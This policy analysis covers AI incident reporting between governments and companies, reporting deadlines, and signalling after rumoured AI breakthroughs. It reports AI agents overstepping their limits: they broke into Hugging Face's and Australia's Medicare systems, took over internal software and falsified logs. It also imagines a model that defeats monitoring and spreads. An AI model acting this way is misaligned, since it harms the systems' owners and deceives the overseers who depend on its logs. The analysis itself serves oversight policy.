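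The channel needs only a shared interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack, so its supporters do not have to show that the two countries trust each other. Bessent told his New York audience that nobody should have illusions about their differences, according to Report. A failed channel would do little harm compared with a war. Opponents have a stronger case against relying on the channel than against having it. An official who expects to be told of any serious incident could take silence as reassurance when the other government has decided not to report one or does not know about it.

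### An advance is not an incident

The published texts do not cover a rival's advance in capability. Both governments describe the channel as one for incidents, and Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. A laboratory that succeeds in building a system able to improve itself has not had an incident, so its owner would see nothing to report.

The duty also falls on the wrong government for this purpose. After a reported breakthrough, the frightened government is the one without the system. It needs to ask a question, but the texts give it no right to ask and do not require an answer. Negotiators could add a right to ask, like the one in Article 5 of the 1971 agreement, without changing the equipment.

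The dialogue has a wider scope than the channel because the two sides can discuss any "risks and benefits", so officials could raise a rumour there. But its sessions are weeks or months apart, and a government that believes it is falling behind every day may not wait for the next one.

Washington has little reason to widen the channel, because it would have to report its own progress to the country it is trying to stay ahead of. Chan also thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve these discussions. If American intelligence reported that a Chinese laboratory had pulled ahead, that confidence would disappear, and the willingness to talk might too.

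An incident notice could create the fear that the channel was meant to prevent. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that a new model escaped from its developer, defeated the monitoring software and spread to computers in several countries before engineers shut it down. This is the accident report the agreement calls for, but it would also show Chinese analysts that an American company has the kind of model they fear. The published texts provide for no further message to address that fear.

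## Channels between AI companies, and from companies to governments

A duty officer in Washington can warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent only after a company has discovered the escape and told the US government. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that a likely reason for a US–China notice would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems in June and July 2026, and documents from the two cases show how long the news took to reach others.

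### The Hugging Face break-in

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an attack by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

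The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows what the company knew on each date:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software, and shut it down. They reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July.
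- **17 July:** Having learned of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert, which nobody connected with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** Staff found Hugging Face login details among files their agents had stored. The two companies compared what they had, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved.
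- **21 July:** OpenAI made this public.

Nine days after the intrusion began and four days after announcing it, Hugging Face learned who had attacked it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report, gives the time to OpenAI's confirmation as roughly ten days.

OpenAI told the victim within a day or so of the last alert, so most of the delay came from not knowing that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it was asking the victim about its own data. If the target had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked Washington that day whether an American system was responsible, OpenAI could have honestly answered that it knew of no connection.

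OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how much the agents were communicating with each other. The software's maker, by contrast, heard about the flaw within a day. Companies have reported software flaws to each other for decades, so staff knew whom to tell and what to say. They had no similar routine for warning outsiders that agents were getting out of their test environment. According to later updates to OpenAI's announcement (2026), on 28 July the company was still notifying the owners of other online services its agents had used.

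### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case the developer knew for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Documents that a minister later released to parliament give the dates, which ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in Australian time:

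| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of it | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 9 |

The notice came 83 days after the break-in, and the prime minister's office learned of it after 92 days. An early news report carried by KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), gave the date of the break-in as 18 July, a month later than the date in the documents.

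OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since the company had found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs. But a short message saying that an agent had probably entered the portal would have taken little effort, and Services Australia could have closed the portal weeks earlier. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of Australian press coverage, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

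The message then went to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the problem, which they rated as low-impact. The government's specialists at Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the problem on 19 September, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had involved the institute. Officials worried that OpenAI would go public before the government was ready, and the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

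Australia is a close American ally, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, could directly contact OpenAI's staff there. An American company whose agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network would have no such relationship with China, and it might fear trouble with both governments if it wrote to the ministry itself. It would probably go to the US government first, so its warning would have to pass through another office.

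### Laws with deadlines

A legal deadline would shorten only the middle part of the Medicare delay. The clock usually starts when a company learns of an incident, so even a law demanding an instant report could not have produced one before OpenAI's own discovery, up to 54 days after the break-in. Several governments have nevertheless set deadlines:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
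| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act. The code gives 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
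| China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Whoever operates the affected network | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies and 4 for most others |

If California's ordinary deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August.

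However, California's law would probably not have applied. It defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt in either case. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs, so that case comes closer to meeting the definition, but a company lawyer could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not risen. Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A company might therefore have no legal duty in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, to report the event that Triolo expects to trigger a message between Washington and Beijing.

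The Chinese deadlines are much shorter because they come from cybersecurity law, which requires the operator of the damaged network to report. A Chinese developer whose agent had broken into someone else's network might not have to report anything under these rules. The rules also sort incidents into four grades, so the proposal from Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese state media account, to grade AI incidents would extend a system that Chinese officials already use.

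One California rule comes closer to covering a breakthrough. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A laboratory whose unreleased model had begun to improve itself might have to report that in its summary. The office, which deals with wildfires and earthquakes, may pass the summary to the federal government but does not have to. Three months is also a long time between summaries if research is accelerating.

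Australia wants a broader duty. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. One is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says this would cover "misaligned behaviour", meaning an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. That would include what happened in June. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not yet create a duty or set a start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. According to HeadTopics, it expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. This would make honest reporting less risky, as NASA's confidential system does for pilots.

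Britain is further behind. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in how the country deals with AI.

Companies in Australia currently decide for themselves whether to disclose these incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment. An Australian official's email, quoted by ACS, describes the framework's deadlines as six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. Those deadlines are for publication, so a victim could still first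 learn of a break-in from a blog post.

### What companies tell each other

For some years, competing AI companies have discussed sharing information about incidents. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on which Cold War confidence-building measures would suit AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of the workshop, lists six: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels showing where content came from, joint testing and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. It also notes that companies would have to take part in many of these, since most developers of AI models are not governments. At the time, no AI agent was known to have broken into a stranger's network on its own, and the workshop proposed incident sharing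 without a mechanism for carrying it out.

The Frontier Model Forum supplied part of a channel between AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 it announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, threats such as attacks on models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

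The last of these could cover some advances. If a member found that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it would have a channel for warning the others, who might be about to build something similar. A faster pace of research is harder to fit in, because it is not in itself a dangerous capability. The agreement also covers only its members, which were all American companies when it was announced. That left out Chinese developers, and Hugging Face was not a member either. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI in July 2026, which suggests that private channels were not giving at least some of them enough information.

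Competition law limits how far such sharing can go. Companies can warn each other about an attacker without much legal risk, but telling each other how fast they are moving, or agreeing to slow down, is riskier. Lawyers have warned that coordination among the big laboratories could count as restricting output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to consider an exemption for work on safety, but Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, thinks none is necessary. Congress granted a similar exemption in a 2015 law that protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats.

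Smaller competitors have reason to be wary of an exemption. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Even if the calls are sincere, this is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow. The right to tell a competitor "our agents have found a way out, check yours" would improve safety without giving the leaders much power over the market.

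Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would turn the companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks, and might test models itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But a federal agency supervises FINRA, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, whereas membership of the AI body would be voluntary. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

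### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter warned that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, could become a race with no time for safety. The company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

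OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success, and to help it instead. The promise is meant to reduce the panic that a reported breakthrough can cause. If competitors expect help, they have less reason to hide their progress, and OpenAI has less reason to cut its own safety tests. But OpenAI alone would decide whether the other project was safety-conscious, and it would have to rely on that project to learn how close it was to success. An agreement between two leading companies to stop competing is also close to what competition lawyers are warning about.

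OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. In 2018 it was a nonprofit with little to sell. It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its investors expect a return and would lose money if it started working for a competitor. Nobody has shown that Anthropic is more likely than not to build AGI within two years, which could trigger the clause, even though METR found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. OpenAI could also say that it is just as close itself. Nobody outside the company can enforce the clause, and few people in 2026 seem to expect OpenAI to act on it.

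### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The pledges of September 2026 require less of the companies and would be easier to check. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down and proposing a three-step plan. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. It would give outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Altman said OpenAI also intended to place outside evaluators in its development teams.

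An evaluator who works inside a laboratory all year could notice a case like the Medicare breach in August and ask why the victim had not heard about it. The evaluator would also have a basis for judging new claims, which visitors who see only what the company prepared lack. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data suggests what such access could produce, although the eleven-week study must have begun in August, before the pledge.

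What outside evaluators can report depends largely on who sets their questions. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face case, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alerts of 27 June and 5 July, when OpenAI might have stopped the agents, fell outside that period. OpenAI described both alerts in its own report, so it was not concealing them, but readers have only the company's account of its most embarrassing decisions.

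An Australian parliamentary committee proposed a version that would take this choice away from the companies. In October it recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia could ask for this in return for letting companies operate or train models in the country, but most of the research happens in the United States, so the US government could insist on it far more easily. It would then hear about an escaped agent from the experts it had placed there, without waiting for a company to finish checking the facts.

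### Could a company reassure a competitor?

If a rumour spread that OpenAI had built a system that improves itself without people, managers at Anthropic or Google might react like a frightened government and shorten their own safety tests to catch up. OpenAI could tell them that the rumour was false.

Investors would be listening too. A company that claims to be moving fast can raise money more easily, so competitors have learned to discount boasts, including the September announcements about AI doing research. A denial, by contrast, may disappoint people who hoped the rumour was true. A company that really had such a system would give up the large sum it could probably raise by announcing it, while a company without one would give up only some excitement. By that measure, a company's denial is a slightly costly signal, and so a little more credible than the same words from a government.

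Under American securities law, a company that misleads investors about something important while selling them shares can face lawsuits and penalties. This makes a denial to investors more believable than the same denial made privately to a competitor.

There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, a self-improving system could be worth more kept secret than announced, because each month of secrecy would lengthen the company's lead. If the company expects that lead to bring in far more than investors would pay today, losing their money is not much of a deterrent to denying the rumour. Second, careful companies often refuse to comment on rumours at all. A company that denied only false rumours would reveal the true ones by staying silent, so its lawyers would tell it to say nothing in either case. Competitors then learn nothing, even when the truth would have reassured them.

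Another problem is that a private assurance would need details to be convincing. The details that matter, such as how fast a company's models are improving and how much computing power it plans to use, are the ones competition lawyers least want companies to exchange. An outside evaluator can avoid this by publishing its conclusion and withholding the evidence, as METR did with its estimate of Anthropic's speed.

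Competitors could believe METR's estimate more readily than Anthropic's own announcement, but it was not reassuring, because it gave them a reason to hurry.

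## What a message could credibly say after a reported breakthrough

To calm a rival, a government needs a message that the rival will find both believable and reassuring. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed was believable but not reassuring. The hypothetical case below shows how much different messages could calm a rival. Its numbers are made up, so they are useful only for comparing the messages.

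### Twenty-four hours after a leak

Suppose that Chinese intelligence officers obtain what looks like an internal memo from an American laboratory.

- **Hour 0:** The memo claims that the laboratory's newest system plans, runs and evaluates its own research without people.
- **Hour 3:** Analysts tell the Chinese leader that there is a 30% chance the memo is accurate. Its format matches earlier leaks, but the laboratory's public models can do nothing like this.
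- **Hour 5:** Officials propose cutting the safety tests on China's newest models from three months to two weeks. The leader will decide at hour 24.
- **Hour 6:** Beijing sends a question over the AI incident channel, although nothing the two governments have published gives it a right to ask.
- **Hour 8:** An American duty officer confirms receipt, and the White House telephones the laboratory.
- **Hour 14:** Washington replies that the memo is false.
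- **Hour 15:** Beijing asks whether outside experts may inspect the laboratory.
- **Hour 22:** Washington answers.

The leader thinks that falling behind for good would be five times as bad as acting now. Acting looks worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *C*, so he will drop the limits if he thinks the memo has more than a 20% chance of being true. He may do so knowing that shorter tests are dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

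### Why a denial changes so little

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon considered why governments cannot avoid wars simply by asking each other what they can do and what they would fight for. In his model, one state makes an announcement and a second state then decides how hard to push the first. If the first state gives up nothing by making the announcement, the second generally behaves the same way whatever it hears. If certain words did make it push less hard, every state that wanted that result would use them, and the words would no longer convey any information.

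The same reasoning applies at hour 14. A government whose laboratory had made the breakthrough would want Beijing to stay calm, so it would probably deny the memo too. Suppose such a government issues a denial 90% of the time and a government without the system always does. Out of 100 similar cases, 30 governments have the system and 27 of them deny the memo, as do all 70 of the others. Of the 97 denials, 27 are false, or about 28%. The denial has lowered the leader's estimate only from 30% to 28%, which is still above 20%.

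Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cheap talk between a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. They showed that the sender will report only a range in which the truth lies, and that reports can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Suppose, for example, that an AI agent has escaped and its government privately knows how serious the escape is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A second government wants to match its response to the seriousness. The first government wants every response to be 0.1 weaker than that, to limit its embarrassment. An exact figure from the first government would not be credible, because it would have a reason to understate the seriousness.

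A two-grade scale will work. If "minor" means below 0.7 and "serious" means above it, the receiver responds with the average of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. A sender whose agent has caused an escape of 0.75 wants a response of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully reports "serious". If the sender wanted responses only 0.05 weaker, three grades would be possible. If it wanted them 0.25 weaker or more, the receiver could learn nothing from any report.

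After a reported breakthrough, the sender wants the rival to do nothing, however advanced the sender's own system is. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes a similar case, in which the two sides' interests are fully opposed and the receiver gains nothing by listening. Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a reckless race, but this does not make an American denial credible, because Washington would still want that, and would issue the same denial, if it had the breakthrough.

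### What an offer of access would add

A message is evidence when its consequences are easier for an honest sender to bear than for a liar. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He used this idea to examine Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

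An offer to let outside experts into the laboratory is a similar risk. If the memo is false, the experts will find nothing, and Washington risks only its other secrets. If the memo is true, they will probably find the system. Suppose that a government without the system offers access 70% of the time and a government with it does so 10% of the time, hoping to hide the system elsewhere. The leader's estimate then depends heavily on the answer:

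| What Washington does | Chance if it has the system | Chance if it does not | Leader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the report | 90% | 100% | 28% |
| Offers access | 10% | 70% | 6% |
| Refuses access | 90% | 30% | 56% |

Only the ratio between the two chances matters. To lower the leader's estimate from 30% to below 20%, Washington needs a message that a government with the system would be less than about 58% as likely to send as a government without it. A government with the system would be 90% as likely to issue the denial and 14% as likely to make the access offer.

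Spending money would not have the same effect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that paying a cost up front is a poor way to do this, because an aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm. If Washington closed a $10 billion data centre to reassure Beijing, a government that expected to dominate the world would gladly do the same. Access is harder to fake because a lying government would expose what it was hiding.

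Honest governments also have good reasons to refuse access, so the example has them refuse 30% of the time. Fearon writes that Russian leaders in 1904 felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own chances at fifty-fifty if he attacked at once. Japan might have obtained concessions by showing Russia its strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe an unsupported claim, and the Japanese might have ruined their plan by explaining it.

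AI laboratories have the same problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even cooperation on safety can expose sensitive information or help a rival catch up.

If the visiting experts had an 80% chance of spotting the system and saw nothing, the leader's estimate would fall from 6% to about 1%. It would not reach zero, because the experts would see only what Washington showed them. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to believe both that the systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. To check the second claim, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

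A more frightened leader would need more than this. If he thought the loss would be a hundred times as bad as the consequences of acting, he would act at any probability above 1%. An access offer would leave his estimate at 6%, and even a clean inspection might not be enough.

Asking for access can also backfire. A calmer leader who put the chance at 15% would leave the limits in place. If he asked for an inspection anyway and Washington refused, his estimate would rise to 35%, and he would drop the limits. A government should therefore consider how it would respond to a refusal before it asks.

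Even a successful inspection goes out of date. Suppose the leader thinks the laboratory has a 5% chance each month of actually making the breakthrough. His estimate of the chance that it has done so rises from 1.2% just after the inspection to more than 20% in the fifth month. This is a version of what Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which two states agree on the facts but one cannot rely on the other to behave the same way later. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies his theory to superintelligence, this problem raises the risk of war more than private information does. Evaluators who stayed in the laboratories, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, could keep renewing the assurance if Beijing trusted them.

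### Ranking the messages

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) offers a useful test for any such message, which it calls "fakeability": how hard it is to send the signal successfully without doing the thing it stands for. By that test, five messages Washington could send rank as follows, from most to least credible:

| Message | Who could confirm it | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
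| "One of our agents has escaped into your network, at these addresses" | The receiver, from its own records | The software flaw the agent is using |
| "Come and inspect the laboratory" | The visiting experts | Computing capacity, training methods and weak security |
| "This is what our public claim means" | Independent evaluators and, in part, the rival's engineers | How the company measures progress, and some unpublished results |
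| "We do not have such a system" | Nobody without access | Almost nothing |
| "We will not deploy it" | Customers, for a public release; nobody, for use inside the laboratory | That there may be something to deploy |

The accident report is the easiest to check, but Beijing would learn nothing from it about whether research had been automated.

A technical explanation may be the most useful message, because Washington can send it within hours and without opening the laboratory to outsiders. Suppose the memo said that AI "leads" most of the research. Anthropic used that word for work that a human still supervises, so the laboratory could explain its own definition, give examples of tasks and describe where people stepped in. A laboratory that had automated its research could invent such an account, but it would have to be consistent and match what engineers can see in the laboratory's public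 models. If 40% of governments with the system could produce an account that passed these tests, compared with 80% of those without it, the leader's estimate would fall to about 18%, just below his threshold.

An explanation only works if the claim is already public or the laboratory admits that the memo is genuine. The explanation also has to come from someone the receiver considers independent. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. Those writers could easily see an American evaluator the same way.

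A promise not to deploy ranks last partly because it concerns the future. A president can break it later, when he has more to gain, and so can his successor. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country seemed to benefit. They suggest putting assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke its word, but admit the assets might have to be enormous to matter.

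Such a promise also suggests that the government making it has the system. If 40% of governments with the system would make the promise and only 10% of those without it would, the leader's estimate would rise to 63%. The promise could still calm him by lowering *L*. If he had thought the loss would be five times the cost of acting and now thought it would be only one and a half times, he would not act while his estimate was below 67%. But he would have to believe the promise, which is harder to check than any other message in the table.

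### When the truth makes a race worse

Better information does not always calm a race, because a government may learn that its rival is close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analysed this with a mathematical model of *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins much more than safety does.

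They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice, and compared three situations.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level, *s*. By cutting safety by a tiny amount, a team raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also runs the extra risk in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

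*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x* / (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. The least capable teams therefore take the most risk.

If every team knows everything, only the gap between the two best teams, *Δ*, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which would be its chance of a successful outcome. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can therefore be as safe as *Δ* / *e* before the second team is tempted to overtake. When the gap is small, the leader must accept very low safety to stay ahead.

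Their formulas give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Risk is always lowest when the teams know nobody's strength, including their own, and usually highest when they know everyone's. If each team knows only its own strength, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. If they also know each other's strength, two strong teams that are close will cut corners too. In the third row, where enmity is moderate and skill counts for little, knowing only one's own strength is riskier than knowing both.

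This is not an argument for secrecy, because the safest case in Armstrong and colleagues' model requires each team not to know its own capability, and a laboratory that has automated its research will know it.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states by adding luck. A state's chance of winning then depends on its lead in the score and on how decisive a lead is. When decisiveness is near zero, the weaker state has almost an even chance, and when it is very high, the slightest lead wins. The paper proves that a race in which neither state knows either side's capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own. In both cases, more decisive races are more dangerous.

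Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on decisiveness, which is how much a small lead determines who wins. In a simulated example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was safer while the decisiveness parameter was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Public knowledge is safer at low decisiveness because a state that discovers it is far behind has no reason to gamble, but at high decisiveness two states that discover they are level both gamble.

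They also found that states choose less safety when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. That fits AI, since a laboratory in either country could lose control of a system.

A report of automated AI research makes a race look likely to have a decisive winner, because a small lead might grow by itself. It could then be dangerous for the Chinese leader to know exactly how far ahead the Americans are. Suppose the inspectors found no self-improving system, so the memo was false, but reported that the Americans were only two months ahead. He might still cut the safety tests to overtake them.

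Inspectors could avoid this by answering only one question, such as whether any system does research without people. Neither paper models a partial answer like this or includes messages between states. Both also assume that everyone reasons correctly from the same starting beliefs, so they don't cover a false rumour. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite other work showing that a state that overestimates its rival may take more risk than it would if it knew the truth. Correcting the memo is therefore safest when the actual gap is wide.

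*Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that if two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower will hold back from a risky technology until it catches up. A leader could also give the follower a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

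*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such races. More than 300 participants played a game in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for a higher immediate payoff but a growing risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

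Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk did not choose the unsafe option less often than those facing 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict the choice. In further analyses, players took more risk when they were behind. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option right after their opponent had done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the fullest analyses.

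These later findings are exploratory, and they come from people playing a short game against a stranger, not from governments. But if leaders behave similarly, Washington might do more good by showing that its laboratories still run their safety tests than by proving how advanced the laboratories are. An evaluator could confirm that the laboratories still run the tests without revealing anything about capability.

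### DeepSeek-R1, a breakthrough anyone could download

A real scare in January 2025 shows how much a call could have added when most of the facts were public. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and said it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American models. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining its methods and let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On 27 January Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump said the release was a wake-up call for American industry.

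A claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for under $6 million alarmed many people. The figure came from the company's December paper on an earlier model, V3, published a month before the alarm. That paper explained that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. R1's weights were verifiable because American engineers could run the model and judge its abilities without trusting DeepSeek. A telephone call from Beijing could not have provided better evidence. Repeating which costs the $6 million figure excluded would not have helped either, because people who had not read DeepSeek's paper would have been no more likely to hear about a diplomatic message.

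The unanswered questions were how many advanced chips DeepSeek had and whether it was holding back a better model. DeepSeek had a strong reason to hide any chips it had obtained despite American export restrictions, and Beijing had little reason to expose it. Beijing could only have denied that there was a better model, and might not have known whether there was one. A call could have helped by putting DeepSeek's engineers in touch with American specialists, but that would have been more a technical explanation than a diplomatic reassurance.

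The openness did not slow the race either. Anyone who tested R1 learned that a Chinese company was close behind, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Armstrong and colleagues would predict roughly this for close rivals who know each other's progress. This is an example of companies speeding up, though, not of a government dropping its limits. Trump did revoke Biden's order on AI safety, but on the day R1 came out, before the panic.

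R1 was an easy case because DeepSeek wanted people to use it. A laboratory that had automated its own research would probably keep the system to itself, so foreign engineers could not download it.

### Silence, deception and slow replies

In the example, a government without the system always denies the memo, so the leader would treat silence as proof that the other government has it. Real governments answer less reliably. The duty officer may not find anyone to ask, or the laboratory's lawyers may forbid any comment. If 40% of governments with the system and 30% of those without it fail to answer by hour 24, silence raises the leader's estimate that the other government has the system from 30% to only 36%. Even that small increase moves his estimate further above the threshold it had already passed.

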